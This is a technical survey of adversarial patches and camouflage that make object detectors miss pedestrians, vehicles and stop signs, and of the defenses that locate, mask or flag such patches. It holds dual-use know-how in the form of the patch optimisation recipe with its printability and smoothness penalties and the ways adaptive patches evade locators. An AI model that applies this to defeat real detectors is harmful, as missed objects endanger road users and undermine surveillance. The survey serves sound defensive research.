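# Detecting and masking adversarial patches and camouflage

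## How printed patterns fool object detectors, and how detection defenses respond

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition model fail when the pattern is in the camera's view. An attacker computes the pattern on a copy of the model, prints it, and sticks it to an object, carries it or props it up nearby. Researchers have used such patterns to hide pedestrians, stop signs and vehicles from object detectors, the models that find and label things in an image. Driverless cars, surveillance cameras and programs that search aerial photographs use object detectors, so a missed object can lead to a collision or an unnoticed intruder.

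Detection defenses search each image for the adversarial pattern and, if they find it, erase it or raise an alarm. They usually run before an existing object detector and leave it unchanged. They have no proof of success, and an attacker who knows how the defense works is more likely to beat it.

### What an object detector outputs

A detector returns a list of boxes for an image, each with four coordinates, a class label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier is an easier target because it returns a single label for the whole picture.

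Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe how YOLO v2 works, a fast detector that several early attacks targeted. It divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box it outputs the position and size, the probability that the box contains an object (the "objectness"), and a probability for each of 80 classes. It then multiplies the objectness by the probability of the most likely class and discards every box whose product is below a threshold, 0.25 by default. Finally, it deletes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, so that each person gets one box.

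To hide a person, an attacker has to push the score of every box around them below that threshold, but doesn't have to make the detector mistake them for something else. The detector then leaves the person off its list, and software that reads the list, such as a car's braking system, has no record of them.

### How an attacker computes a patch

The printed patch goes back to *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). The researchers photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimized the sticker over many photographs at once, so an attacker could print it and use it without knowing anything about the scene.

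Detectors at first seemed harder to fool than classifiers. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested signs that had fooled a classifier and found that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognized them. It argued that, to fool a detector, a pattern would have to work across changes in scale, viewing angle and lighting, and across variations in where the detector placed its box. Despite these difficulties, Eykholt and colleagues succeeded less than a year later, in 2018. They put an adversarial poster over a stop sign, and YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors.

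The recipe that most attackers now follow holds the detector fixed and trains the patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give a general form of it. With the average over transformations written out, it reads:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x,\delta,t)),\, y\big)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{tv}(\delta)$$

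Here δ is the patch, a grid of pixel colors. The photograph x comes from a training collection X, and t is a random transformation from a set T. The function A pastes the transformed patch onto the photograph, f is the detector, and y is the true label of the object. To hide a person, the attacker sets the loss 𝓛 to the confidence that the detector still gives to that person. 𝔼 is the average over photographs and transformations. The last term penalizes patches that are not smooth, and λ sets its weight.

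Training starts with a patch of random pixels. The computer pastes the patch onto a batch of photographs and runs the detector to get the scores. Every operation between the patch's pixels and the score has a derivative, so the computer can calculate which small change in each pixel's color would lower the score. It makes those changes, then repeats the process with new photographs and new transformations.

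The random transformations are needed because a pattern that works on one exact image tends to stop working when the camera moves. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by optimizing the average result over a range of rotations, sizes, lighting conditions and camera noise, a method they named Expectation over Transformation. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern, took 100 photographs of it from various viewpoints, and found that a classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of them. The wider the range of conditions a pattern must work under, the more the attacker has to change the object's appearance.

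Two penalties keep the result printable. The smoothness penalty, or total variation, adds up the color differences between neighboring pixels:

$$L_{tv}(\delta) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

For each pixel, a is the difference in color from the pixel below it and b the difference from the pixel to its right. The penalty steers the optimizer away from fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur into gray anyway. The printability penalty takes each pixel of the patch, finds the nearest color in a set C of colors that a printer can produce, and adds up the distances:

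$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in \delta} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

Printers cover a smaller range of colors than screens, and they often shift the colors they can print. Without a penalty on unprintable colors, the optimizer may rely on them.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, combined these techniques to hide people, who vary far more in appearance than stop signs. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch at a fixed position in each person's box, rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way and randomly varying its size, brightness, contrast and noise. They compared three losses. Lowering the score for the class "person" left 77.58% of the people detected, partly because the detector tended to report another class instead. Lowering the product of class score and objectness left 39.31%, and one resulting patch resembled a teddy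 bear. Lowering objectness alone left 26.46%. A square of random noise left 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

Those percentages come from patches pasted into images by software. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch on cardboard, about 40 cm square, and filmed people holding it. It seemed to work "quite well" as long as the holder kept it in the right place, but they did not report how often it worked. The patch also transferred poorly to detectors with a different architecture.

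Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated for several rounds between computing a patch against YOLOv10 and training the detector to resist it, with each new patch targeting the hardened detector. Patches from later rounds did more damage than first-round patches, and the hardened detectors only partly recovered their normal performance.

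### What the pattern does and how much it covers

A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced the terms in *Seeing isn't Believing*. They built both kinds of attack and fooled detectors at distances from 1 to 25 meters and at angles up to 60 degrees to either side. Most research on defense addresses hiding attacks. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gives the usual reason, which is that a car will still brake if it mistakes an oncoming vehicle for a pedestrian, but not if it detects nothing. Appearing attacks matter too, since they could overwhelm a road-sign detector with false stop signs.

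A printed pattern can hide an object from a detector without touching it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) presented a single patch that suppressed nearly every detection by YOLOv3, including those of objects some distance from the patch. Brown and colleagues had wrongly expected a patch to affect only the part of the image it occupied. A patch's reach depends on how much of the image each internal feature of the network draws on. When that area is large, Xiang and Mittal point out, a small patch can corrupt most of the features. For vehicles seen from above, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) distinguishes patches on the vehicle from patches on the ground beside it.

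Patches also differ from textures. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sorts attacks by how much of the object's surface they alter, from faint changes to individual pixels, to bounded patches, to changes in the whole object's appearance. Adversarial textures are at the whole-object end because they cover most or all of the surface, as clothing or paint. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also distinguishes patch-based from texture-based attacks.

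The standard patch in tests on people is small by comparison. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) follows Thys and colleagues in making the patch's side one fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. If the box is twice as tall as it is wide, the patch covers a tenth of its area. Blacking out a patch that size leaves most of the person visible to the detector, whereas blacking out a full-body texture hides the person too.

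### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Every score depends on which boxes count as correct. A predicted box must have the right class and overlap the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far right. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67, which passes the common cutoff of 0.5. If the predicted box is 40 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.43 and the box counts as an error.

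Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall for one class of object. To compute it, the evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence, calculates precision and recall at each step down the list, and takes the area under the precision-recall curve, as described in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). Papers on patches usually report AP on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher AP under attack means a better defense.

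Suppose a test set contains four people, and a detector returns boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The 0.70 box is on a lamp post and the other three are on people, so the detector misses one person. Precision stays at 1 until half the people are found, and the last box brings recall to 75% at a precision of 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, which gives an AP of about 69, and the miss rate is 25%. If the person in the 0.90 box then carries a patch that hides them from the detector, AP falls to about 42 and the miss rate rises to 50%.

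Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attacker gets the intended result, so a lower ASR means a better defense. For photographs of real people, Zhang and colleagues count a success when no "person" box with confidence above 0.5 overlaps the person with an IoU above 0.5. AP and ASR can disagree. If the patch in the example had only lowered the second person's score from 0.90 to 0.40, the correct box would still be on the ranked list and AP would fall only to 62.5, but the attack on that person would count as a success under this rule. Other papers count video frames or use a different confidence cutoff, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

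### Locate, mask, fill, detect again

According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), a prevailing defense is to find the patch and then mask it or paint over it before detection. This defense has four steps. In the frame below, a woman holding a patch on a board walks past a camera, and a man in a checked scarf walks behind her. The scores are invented for illustration. The detector would give the woman 0.92 without the board, but it gives her 0.14 with it, below the cutoff of 0.5. It gives the man 0.88.

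1. **Locate.** The locator gives each pixel a suspicion score. It may measure how sharply colors change, how disordered a region is or how strongly the region excites the detector's internal features, or it may be a second network trained on examples of patches. The board scores about 0.85, the scarf 0.55 and the wall 0.10.
2. **Mask.** The defense marks every pixel above a chosen level, here 0.5. The mask covers nearly all of the board, and also the scarf.
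3. **Fill.** It replaces the marked pixels with black, a blur or invented background.
4. **Detect again.** The detector runs on the repaired image. The woman now scores 0.81. The man, who has lost his scarf, slips to 0.79. Both are back on the list.

The repair can also fail in the same frame. If the locator marks only half of the board, the other half may still keep the woman's score at 0.30. If the mask extends over her torso, it removes the patch but also most of the evidence that she is there, and she may score 0.35. The locator would also mark the scarf when no attacker is present, which would lower the man's score somewhat.

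Instead of repairing the image, a defense can leave it unchanged and warn that something in it looks like an attack. Xiang and Mittal built an alarm that works without looking for the patch. It runs a second model alongside the ordinary detector. This model resists patches by design and estimates only whether some object is present at each location. The system issues an alert when this model finds an object where the detector has no matching box. With an alarm, the defense doesn't have to restore the missing object, but a person or a fallback system has to act on the alert, and each false alarm makes people a little less patient.

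### What a certified defense guarantees, and what it assumes

A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the result, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defense. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a proof can work for detectors. The method draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out one side and then the other. Wherever a single patch sits, at least one line misses it, so one of that line's two masked images doesn't contain the patch. If the detector can still find the object in such patch-free images for every position the patch could take, no choice of pixels inside the patch can hide the object.

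The defense runs without any information about the patch, but its certificates apply only to a specific threat, such as one square patch that fills 1% of the image, because, as Xiang and colleagues note, nobody can certify robustness against an attacker of unknown capability. They concentrate on a single patch, which must not cover the whole object. The certificate guarantees only that the system will report a box of the right class that covers at least part of the object, and it holds only for some objects. The earlier *DetectorGuard*, which guarantees that the system will either detect the object or raise an alert, could certify roughly 30% of the objects in one standard image collection and 10% in another, even when the patch filled just 1% of the image and was far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* raised such figures by a factor of two to six.

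Certification also takes a lot of computing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses 36 masks, chosen so that at least one fully covers the patch in any permitted position. To certify one image, the classifier has to label it correctly under every pair of masks, which takes 666 evaluations. Researchers are still widening what a certificate can cover. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended guaranteed alarms to images that the model already misclassifies, which earlier methods of that kind could not certify.

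Detection defenses offer no proof of robustness, so they don't need to fix the size or number of patches in advance. The same locator can run on a frame with one patch or five. They rely instead on a looser assumption, that the pattern differs from the rest of the scene in some way the locator can measure. An attacker who knows what the locator measures can add a term to the loss and train a patch that lowers both the detector's score and the locator's score. Zheng and colleagues did this to a defense that looks for abrupt color changes. They put more weight on smoothness during training, and the patch got past the defense more easily.

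## Finding the patch from the model's own reactions

A patch that covers a tenth of a person has to cancel the evidence from the other nine tenths. It usually does this by producing strong signals inside the model, and one family of defenses uses those signals to find the patch. These defenses need access to the model's internals, but their designers don't have to know in advance what a patch will look like.

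### Why a small patch leaves a trace

Most of these models are convolutional networks, which turn a picture into grids called feature maps that become coarser from one stage to the next. Each grid position holds a feature vector, a list of numbers describing that part of the picture. Many image classifiers average these vectors over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and calculate each class's score from the average.

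Suppose the last grid has 49 positions (7 by 7), and in a photograph of a dog each adds one point to "dog" and none to "toaster". A toaster patch takes over a 3 by 3 block, so those nine positions stop adding to "dog", but the other 40 still add 40 points. To change the label, the nine positions have to add more than 40 points to "toaster", or about 4.5 each, compared with one point from an ordinary position.

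Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, worked this out mathematically. Let f be the feature vector at position (i, j) of the clean image and f* the change that the patch causes there. With some simplifying assumptions, the patch can change the label only if

$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_{i,j}\|f^*_{i,j}\| \;>\; \sum_{i,j}\|f_{i,j}\|$$

The double bars denote a vector's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The √2 comes from the attacker's best case, in which every change points equally toward the target class and away from the true one.

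A position in a feature map depends mainly on the pixels near the center of the image area it covers, and the influence of pixels farther out falls off like a bell curve. The patch's changes are therefore concentrated around the patch, and the few vectors there have to be long enough to satisfy the inequality. For the classifier ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues calculated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times as long as the average clean vector. This held for 99.2% of their test images. The ratio at the center of the patch also grew with depth, from 1.05 after the first of the network's four stages to 3.39 after the last.

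*PatchGuard* (2020), a certified defense, relies on similar reasoning. In its networks, each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features and has to push them to abnormally high values.

### Saliency maps and the paste test

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) compares a patch to a visible watermark, which software can find and remove. A saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly it influences the model's output. The influential pixels are scattered in an ordinary photograph but cluster densely around the patch in a patched one.

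Hayes's defense computes the saliency map for the label that the classifier gave an image, keeps the pixels above a threshold, closes small gaps between them and drops regions that are too small. Then it blacks out the remaining regions and runs the classifier again. Hayes tested it on the classifier VGG-19 with 400 photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and patches computed separately for each image. The defense recovered from 98% of successful attacks when the patch covered 2% of the image, 93% at 5%, 67% at 10% and 15% at 25%.

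A version that was given the patch's location and filled in the area from its edges still recovered from 68.5% of the attacks at the largest size. The two versions use different fills, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty with large patches is finding them. Weak attacks were also harder to find. When the attacker stopped as soon as the label changed to any other label, the defense recovered from only 63% of attacks, even at the 2% patch size. A patch that only just changes the label has less influence on the output, so it shows up less clearly on the map.

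The defense can also black out salient regions of clean images, such as a dog's face that explains the label "dog". VGG-19's accuracy on clean images fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. Yu and colleagues later measured a much larger drop on ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 42.4%.

Hayes also found that an attacker can easily get around the defense by spreading out the altered pixels so that no region is dense enough to keep. When the attacker still altered 2% of the pixels but could scatter them over a quarter of the image, recovery fell from 98% to 30%, and it fell to under 5% when they could be scattered over the whole image. A printed patch can't alter pixels all over a scene, though a large poster could carry sparse dots. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) found that simple attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system also broke most of the other defenses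 that clean up the image first.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) added a test to tell a patch from an ordinary salient object. The test relies on attackers wanting a patch that works in any scene. If you cut out a dog's face and paste it into a corner of other photographs, the model still gives most of them their original labels, but if you paste in a toaster patch, it labels many of them as toasters.

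SentiNet starts with Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse heat map of the image regions supporting the classifier's label, and keeps everything above 15% of the map's maximum. It then subtracts the regions that support other likely labels, pastes what remains onto 100 clean test images, and counts how many take on the suspicious label. A large region could change labels just by covering things up, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents and records the classifier's confidence. A patch scores high on both measures. SentiNet learns the normal range of both from clean images alone and flags anything outside it.

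SentiNet detected 333 of 338 successful attacks that used a toaster patch covering about a quarter of the image, and it raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. With two patches at once, it detected 368 of 369 successful attacks. Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the 541 frames with the patch and about a tenth of the 610 frames without it.

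SentiNet also tests patches trained to fool the classifier while staying off the heat map. At the best balance between the two goals, about 10% managed both, which is good evidence for the trace argument, at least on classifiers. But partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image evaded detection and still fooled the classifier 90% of the time. A patch made for one particular image could also get through, because it need not affect the other images that SentiNet pastes it on. Each check took about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow for a car.

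### Unusually strong activations

Yu and colleagues turned their observation about vector length into a defense that doesn't look for the patch at all. They insert a layer that shortens any vector much longer than average:

$$g_{i,j} = \frac{f_{i,j}}{\|f_{i,j}\|}\;\min\!\big(\|f_{i,j}\|,\; \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big)$$

Here g is the vector that the layer passes on, the bar denotes the average length over the whole feature map, and α sets the limit. If the average length is 10 and α is 1.1, a vector of length 34 shrinks to 11 and keeps its direction, while a vector of length 9 passes unchanged. Yu and colleagues put the layer after each block of the network, so the patch loses influence at each one. The defense needs neither a mask nor a fill.

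They tested clipping with adaptive attacks, training each patch against the defended network. Under the standard toaster patch, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.3% without a defense and 59.6% with clipping, compared with 33.8% for *PatchGuard* and 32.3% for Hayes's method. Clipping lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points, to 73.3%, and added about 5% to the computation.

The defense weakens when the patch's influence spreads out. In a separate run with α at 1.0, accuracy under attack fell from 58.3% to 55.4% when the patch was four times as wide as it was tall, and to 50.6% when the attacker tailored the patch to a single image. Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025). Kim, Yu and Ro (2022), in *Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection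 via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy*, used a related cue, the energy of the patch's internal features, to defend object detectors.

Z-Mask, which Rossolini and colleagues published in 2023, uses over-activation to produce a mask. According to *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), it compares the model's activations with statistics from clean images and builds two heat maps of over-activation, one from shallow layers and one from deep ones. Small neural networks combine the maps into a mask and a single number for the overall degree of over-activation. The defense applies the mask only if that number exceeds a threshold, which should spare many clean images the kind of damage that Hayes's method caused. But Z-Mask depends on thresholds that suit one model and one kind of image, and its evaluation didn't cover several patches on the same object.

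### One threshold or many

A fixed threshold is a particular problem when an image contains two patches of different strength. In a 12 by 12 feature map, for example, a strong patch might produce nine neighboring activation values of 10, a weaker patch nine values of 6, and a face nine values of 3, with the remaining 117 positions at 1. The defense marks every position whose value is at least a chosen share of the map's maximum, which is 10 here. Without the patches, the maximum would be 3, from the face.

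| Threshold (share of maximum) | Marked with both patches | Marked without patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 positions in 1 cluster | 9 positions in 1 cluster |
| 0.5 | 18 positions in 2 clusters | 9 positions in 1 cluster |
| 0.2 | 27 positions in 3 clusters | all 144 positions in 1 cluster |

At a threshold of 0.8, the defense marks only the strong patch. If it blacks out that patch and stops, the weaker one can keep the person hidden. The defense also can't detect the attack from the counts at 0.8, because they are the same as in the clean scene, where the marked cluster is the face. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the weaker patch here, but an attacker who knew that could train the patch to stay at 4. Across all three thresholds, however, the counts differ greatly, with 9, 18 and 27 positions in the attacked scene and 9, 9 and 144 in the clean one.

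Byrd Victorica and colleagues built SpaNN on that difference. It adds up the activations of the model's first convolutional layer into one map and applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 0.95 of the maximum. At each threshold, it marks the positions that pass and groups neighboring ones into clusters. It then records four quantities: the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, uses the four resulting curves to score how likely an attack is.

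The SpaNN paper compares its method with Themis, a 2023 defense that applies one threshold to the same layer, looks for dense regions and raises an alarm if covering one of them changes the model's output. On ImageNet photographs with a single patch, Themis distinguished successful attacks from clean images with 97.7% accuracy, slightly better than SpaNN's 96.7%. Themis fell to 63.9% with two patches and 57.8% with four, where guessing would score 50%, while SpaNN stayed at about 97%. When Themis covers one of two patches, the other probably still determines the label, so the output doesn't change and Themis raises no alarm. SpaNN's running time also doesn't depend on the number of patches.

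SpaNN was tested against an attacker who knew about the defense and added its score to the loss used to train the patches. As the attacker put more weight on staying undetected, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN lost its ability to flag them. The test covered only single patches on pedestrians.

SpaNN only raises an alarm, so its accuracy may be a poor guide to how well a complete system would protect people. When Zheng and colleagues benchmarked 11 defenses, the average precision for the attacked objects matched overall performance better than accuracy in finding patches did. SpaNN also depends on examples of attacks. When its developers trained a version on clean images alone, it scored between 51% and 76%, depending on the number of thresholds, against a single natural-looking patch on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs.

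### Concepts and robot controllers

Two more recent defenses look for the patch in the concepts or features that a model has learned. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) collects images that the classifier assigns to each class, splits its internal activations on them into a handful of recurring components, or concepts, and ranks these by how much each affects the prediction. For a new image, the defense takes the two most influential concepts of the predicted class, maps where each one is active and blurs the top 5% of pixels on each map. It does this to every image without first checking for a patch. If a patch has changed the label to "toaster", the defense blurs the areas where toaster concepts are most active, which should be where the patch is.

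On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-50 labeled 94% to 96% of successfully attacked images correctly after the blurring, for patches covering 1% to 3% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.9%. PatchCleanser, a certified defense that needs to know the patch's size, scored 90% to 92% under attack and 96.9% on clean images in a version with three masks instead of six. The comparison favors concept-based masking because the attackers trained their patches against the undefended classifier, while PatchCleanser's proof also covers attackers who know the defense. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker might manipulate the concept maps, and leave that test to later work. When the method blurred 1% of pixels instead of 5%, accuracy under attack dropped to between 52% and 62%.

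Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, applied a similar idea to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched a patch on and off during simulated robot tasks and picked the feature whose activity followed the patch most consistently. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal state, to recognize when the patch was in view. At each step the defense computes

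$$\tilde{h} = h - g\,\lambda\,z\,d$$

where h is the internal state, z is how active the patch feature is and d is the feature's direction. The number λ sets how much of the feature to remove, and g is 1 if the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise.

In 500 simulated runs with the model π0.5, the patch appeared in ten short bursts per run and cut the share of completed tasks from 54.4% to 26.0%. The defense raised it to 32.4%. With three bursts the gain was only 2.4 points, or 12 runs out of 500, and on a second model, SmolVLA, the gains were about one point. Differences that small could be chance. Removing the feature all the time, without waiting for the probe, was much worse. With three bursts, the robot then completed only 9.4% of its tasks.

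The defense helps only if the patch comes and goes. When the patch stayed in view for the whole run, completion fell from 12.4% without the defense to 9.0% with it, and a sticker on a table would normally stay in view. The probe's detections also depend on the patches in its training data. The probe that Horiba and colleagues trained on optimized patches flagged every frame with a square of random noise, but only 6% of frames with a white square. An unoptimized picture of a robot gripper did more damage than the optimized patch, cutting completion to 4.4%. With a new probe trained on that picture, the defense restored 33.6%.

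### When the attack suppresses a response

Hayes's method, SentiNet's main tests and feature norm clipping all address classifiers, where the patch has to give a wrong label the highest score. A hiding attack only has to lower an object detector's scores. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) describe the dense cluster on the saliency map as typical of adversarial patches in general, although Hayes observed it on classifiers.

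Saliency maps are harder to use against hiding attacks on detectors, because they explain an output. A classifier always returns a label that can be traced back to the pixels, but after a successful hiding attack, the detector returns no box for the person. A defense could instead trace the scores of all 1,805 candidate boxes in YOLO v2, but most of those are low because the boxes contain no object. The paste test would also have to change, by pasting the suspicious region onto photographs of people and counting how many the detector then misses. Chou and colleagues tested one detector, Faster R-CNN, and got their weakest result, catching 85% of attacks with false alarms on 13% of clean images. They attributed this to its coarser heat maps. That attack changed a stop sign's label to a warning sign rather than hiding it, and it used a trigger that the attacker had planted during training.

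The argument about vector length also changes for a detector like YOLO, which scores each grid cell separately, so a patch doesn't have to outweigh every other position in the image. It still has to overcome the evidence from the rest of the person's body. It can do this by producing strong activations that later layers multiply by negative weights, so a low final score can accompany a strong reaction inside the network. It can also weaken the activations that signal a person, which wouldn't leave an unusually long vector. The inequality from Yu and colleagues doesn't rule that out, since they derived it for classifiers with global average pooling.

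SpaNN provides the best direct evidence that an activation cue works here. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it on hiding patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues, then tested it on a natural-looking patch that was not in its training data, again with YOLO v2 as the detector. On photographs of pedestrians, it separated successful attacks from clean images with 90.2% accuracy, or 95.1% when each person carried two patches. Themis scored 87.9% and 92.6%. On Pascal VOC, SpaNN scored 86.1% with one patch.

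Those results are below SpaNN's 97% on ImageNet, but they show that hiding patches leave a usable trace. SpaNN finds this trace in the first layer, which responds to simple features like edges and colors, well before the network computes a score for "person". SpaNN was also about as accurate on patches that failed to hide anyone. The trace therefore seems to come from how the early layers respond to the pattern, and a hiding patch with plainer edges and colors might leave less of it.

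## Finding the patch from gradients, entropy and compression

The edges and colors that trigger SpaNN are already in the photograph, and several defenses measure them there without using the protected model. These defenses assume that an optimized patch is busier than ordinary scenery, with more abrupt changes and more shades in a small area, and they differ mainly in how they measure busyness. Since they need only the pixels, they also work with a detector whose internals its owner can't inspect.

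### Evidence that optimized patches are busy

An attacker has to fit a lot of influence into a small area. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, argue that this forces the patch toward high entropy, a measure of how varied its pixels are. They trained a patch with the method of Brown and colleagues, starting from a uniform square, and tracked its entropy. It soon rose above the average for natural images of the same size and ended up close to that of random noise. They also compared squares of 50 by 50 pixels cut from ordinary photographs and from a collection of patches. The average entropy of the patch squares was at least about 30% higher, although the two groups overlapped slightly.

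*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* compared optimized patches with 16 areas sampled at random from photographs of pedestrians, at six levels of detail. The patches had clearly stronger contrasts than the sampled areas at the five finest levels, and about the same contrast at the coarsest.

Both comparisons are between averages, but a defense has to tell a patch from the busiest parts of a scene, which is harder than telling it from a typical part.

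### Gradient smoothing

The most direct measure of busyness is how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, compute this gradient for every pixel x from the changes in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b:

$$\|\nabla x\| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

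The attacker's smoothness penalty adds up essentially the same quantity, so a patch trained with a strong penalty is already harder for this defense to find.

The defense rescales the gradients so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. If a block's average gradient is above 0.1, the block keeps its gradients, and otherwise the defense sets them to zero. Without this step, it would alter every edge in the picture, including the outlines of the objects that the model has to recognize. Finally it darkens each pixel in proportion to its remaining gradient, ĝ:

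$$x' = x\,(1 - \lambda\,\hat{g})$$

λ sets the strength, and the defense limits the product λĝ to between 0 and 1. With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a brightness of 200 and a gradient of 0.2 drops to 108, and any pixel with a gradient above 0.43 turns black. The defense therefore masks and fills in one operation, and the low-gradient parts of a marked block stay almost unchanged.

Naseer and colleagues tested gradient smoothing on the classifier Inception v3, which labeled 75.6% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs correctly. A square of noise computed for each image and placed near its border cut this to 11.0% when it covered 2% of the image and to 0.8% when it covered 4%. Smoothing raised accuracy to 70.9% for the smaller square and 69.4% for the larger, but lowered it by 4.6 points on clean images. Hayes's saliency method came fairly close under attack, with 64.6% for the larger square,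 but it lowered accuracy on clean images to 52.8%. Resaving the images as lower-quality JPEGs, a common remedy for faint perturbations, gave 45% for the smaller square and 22% for the larger.

These attacks suited the defense because they put no limit on how rough the noise could be and nobody had to print it. The rescaling also makes the defense depend on the sharpest edge in the picture. If a photograph contains a black window frame against a bright sky, that edge gets the value 1 and everything else, including a patch, gets a lower value than it would in a softer photograph.

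### Entropy of a small window, worked by hand

Entropy measures variety instead of abruptness. For a window of pixels, let p be the share of pixels that have a given shade s. The entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{s} p_s \log_2 p_s$$

A window of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 pixels. On a blank wall, they all have the same shade, so p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If half the pixels have one dark shade and half have one light shade, each shade contributes 1/2 × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. If all 64 pixels have different shades, each shade contributes 1/64 × 6, so the entropy is 6 bits, the maximum for a window of this size. A larger window can reach 8 bits, because an ordinary grayscale image has 256 shades.

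The table gives the entropy of these and some other invented windows, along with the average difference between side-by-side pixels. This difference, on a scale from 0 to 255, is a rough stand-in for the gradient.

| Window of 64 pixels | Entropy (bits) | Average difference between neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 |
| Dark left half and light right half, 100 shades apart | 1 | 14 |
| Fine checkerboard of the same two shades | 1 | 100 |
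| Soft shadow, one shade lighter with each pixel to the right or down | 3.7 | 1 |
| Smoothed patch, 16 shades in blobs of four pixels | 4 | 39 |
| Foliage, 32 shades scattered over two pixels each | 5 | 43 |
| Random noise, 64 different shades | 6 | 87 |

The foliage scores higher than the patch on both measures, so any threshold low enough to mark the patch also marks the leaves. Camouflage netting, a mesh of small gaps and shadows, would cause much the same problem, as would rubble, with its many edges at all angles.

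The measures also make different mistakes. Entropy depends only on how many pixels have each shade, not where they are, so a soft shadow scores almost as high as the patch. A fine checkerboard has the sharpest changes in the table but only 1 bit of entropy. It therefore makes sense to combine the measures, as Zhou, Gao and colleagues did in *Information Distribution Based Defense Against Physical Attacks on Object Detection* (2020). Their defense slides a window over the image, flags areas with high entropy, and then filters them by the sum of the pixel gradients inside each area. Such a filter could remove the soft shadow in the table but not the foliage.

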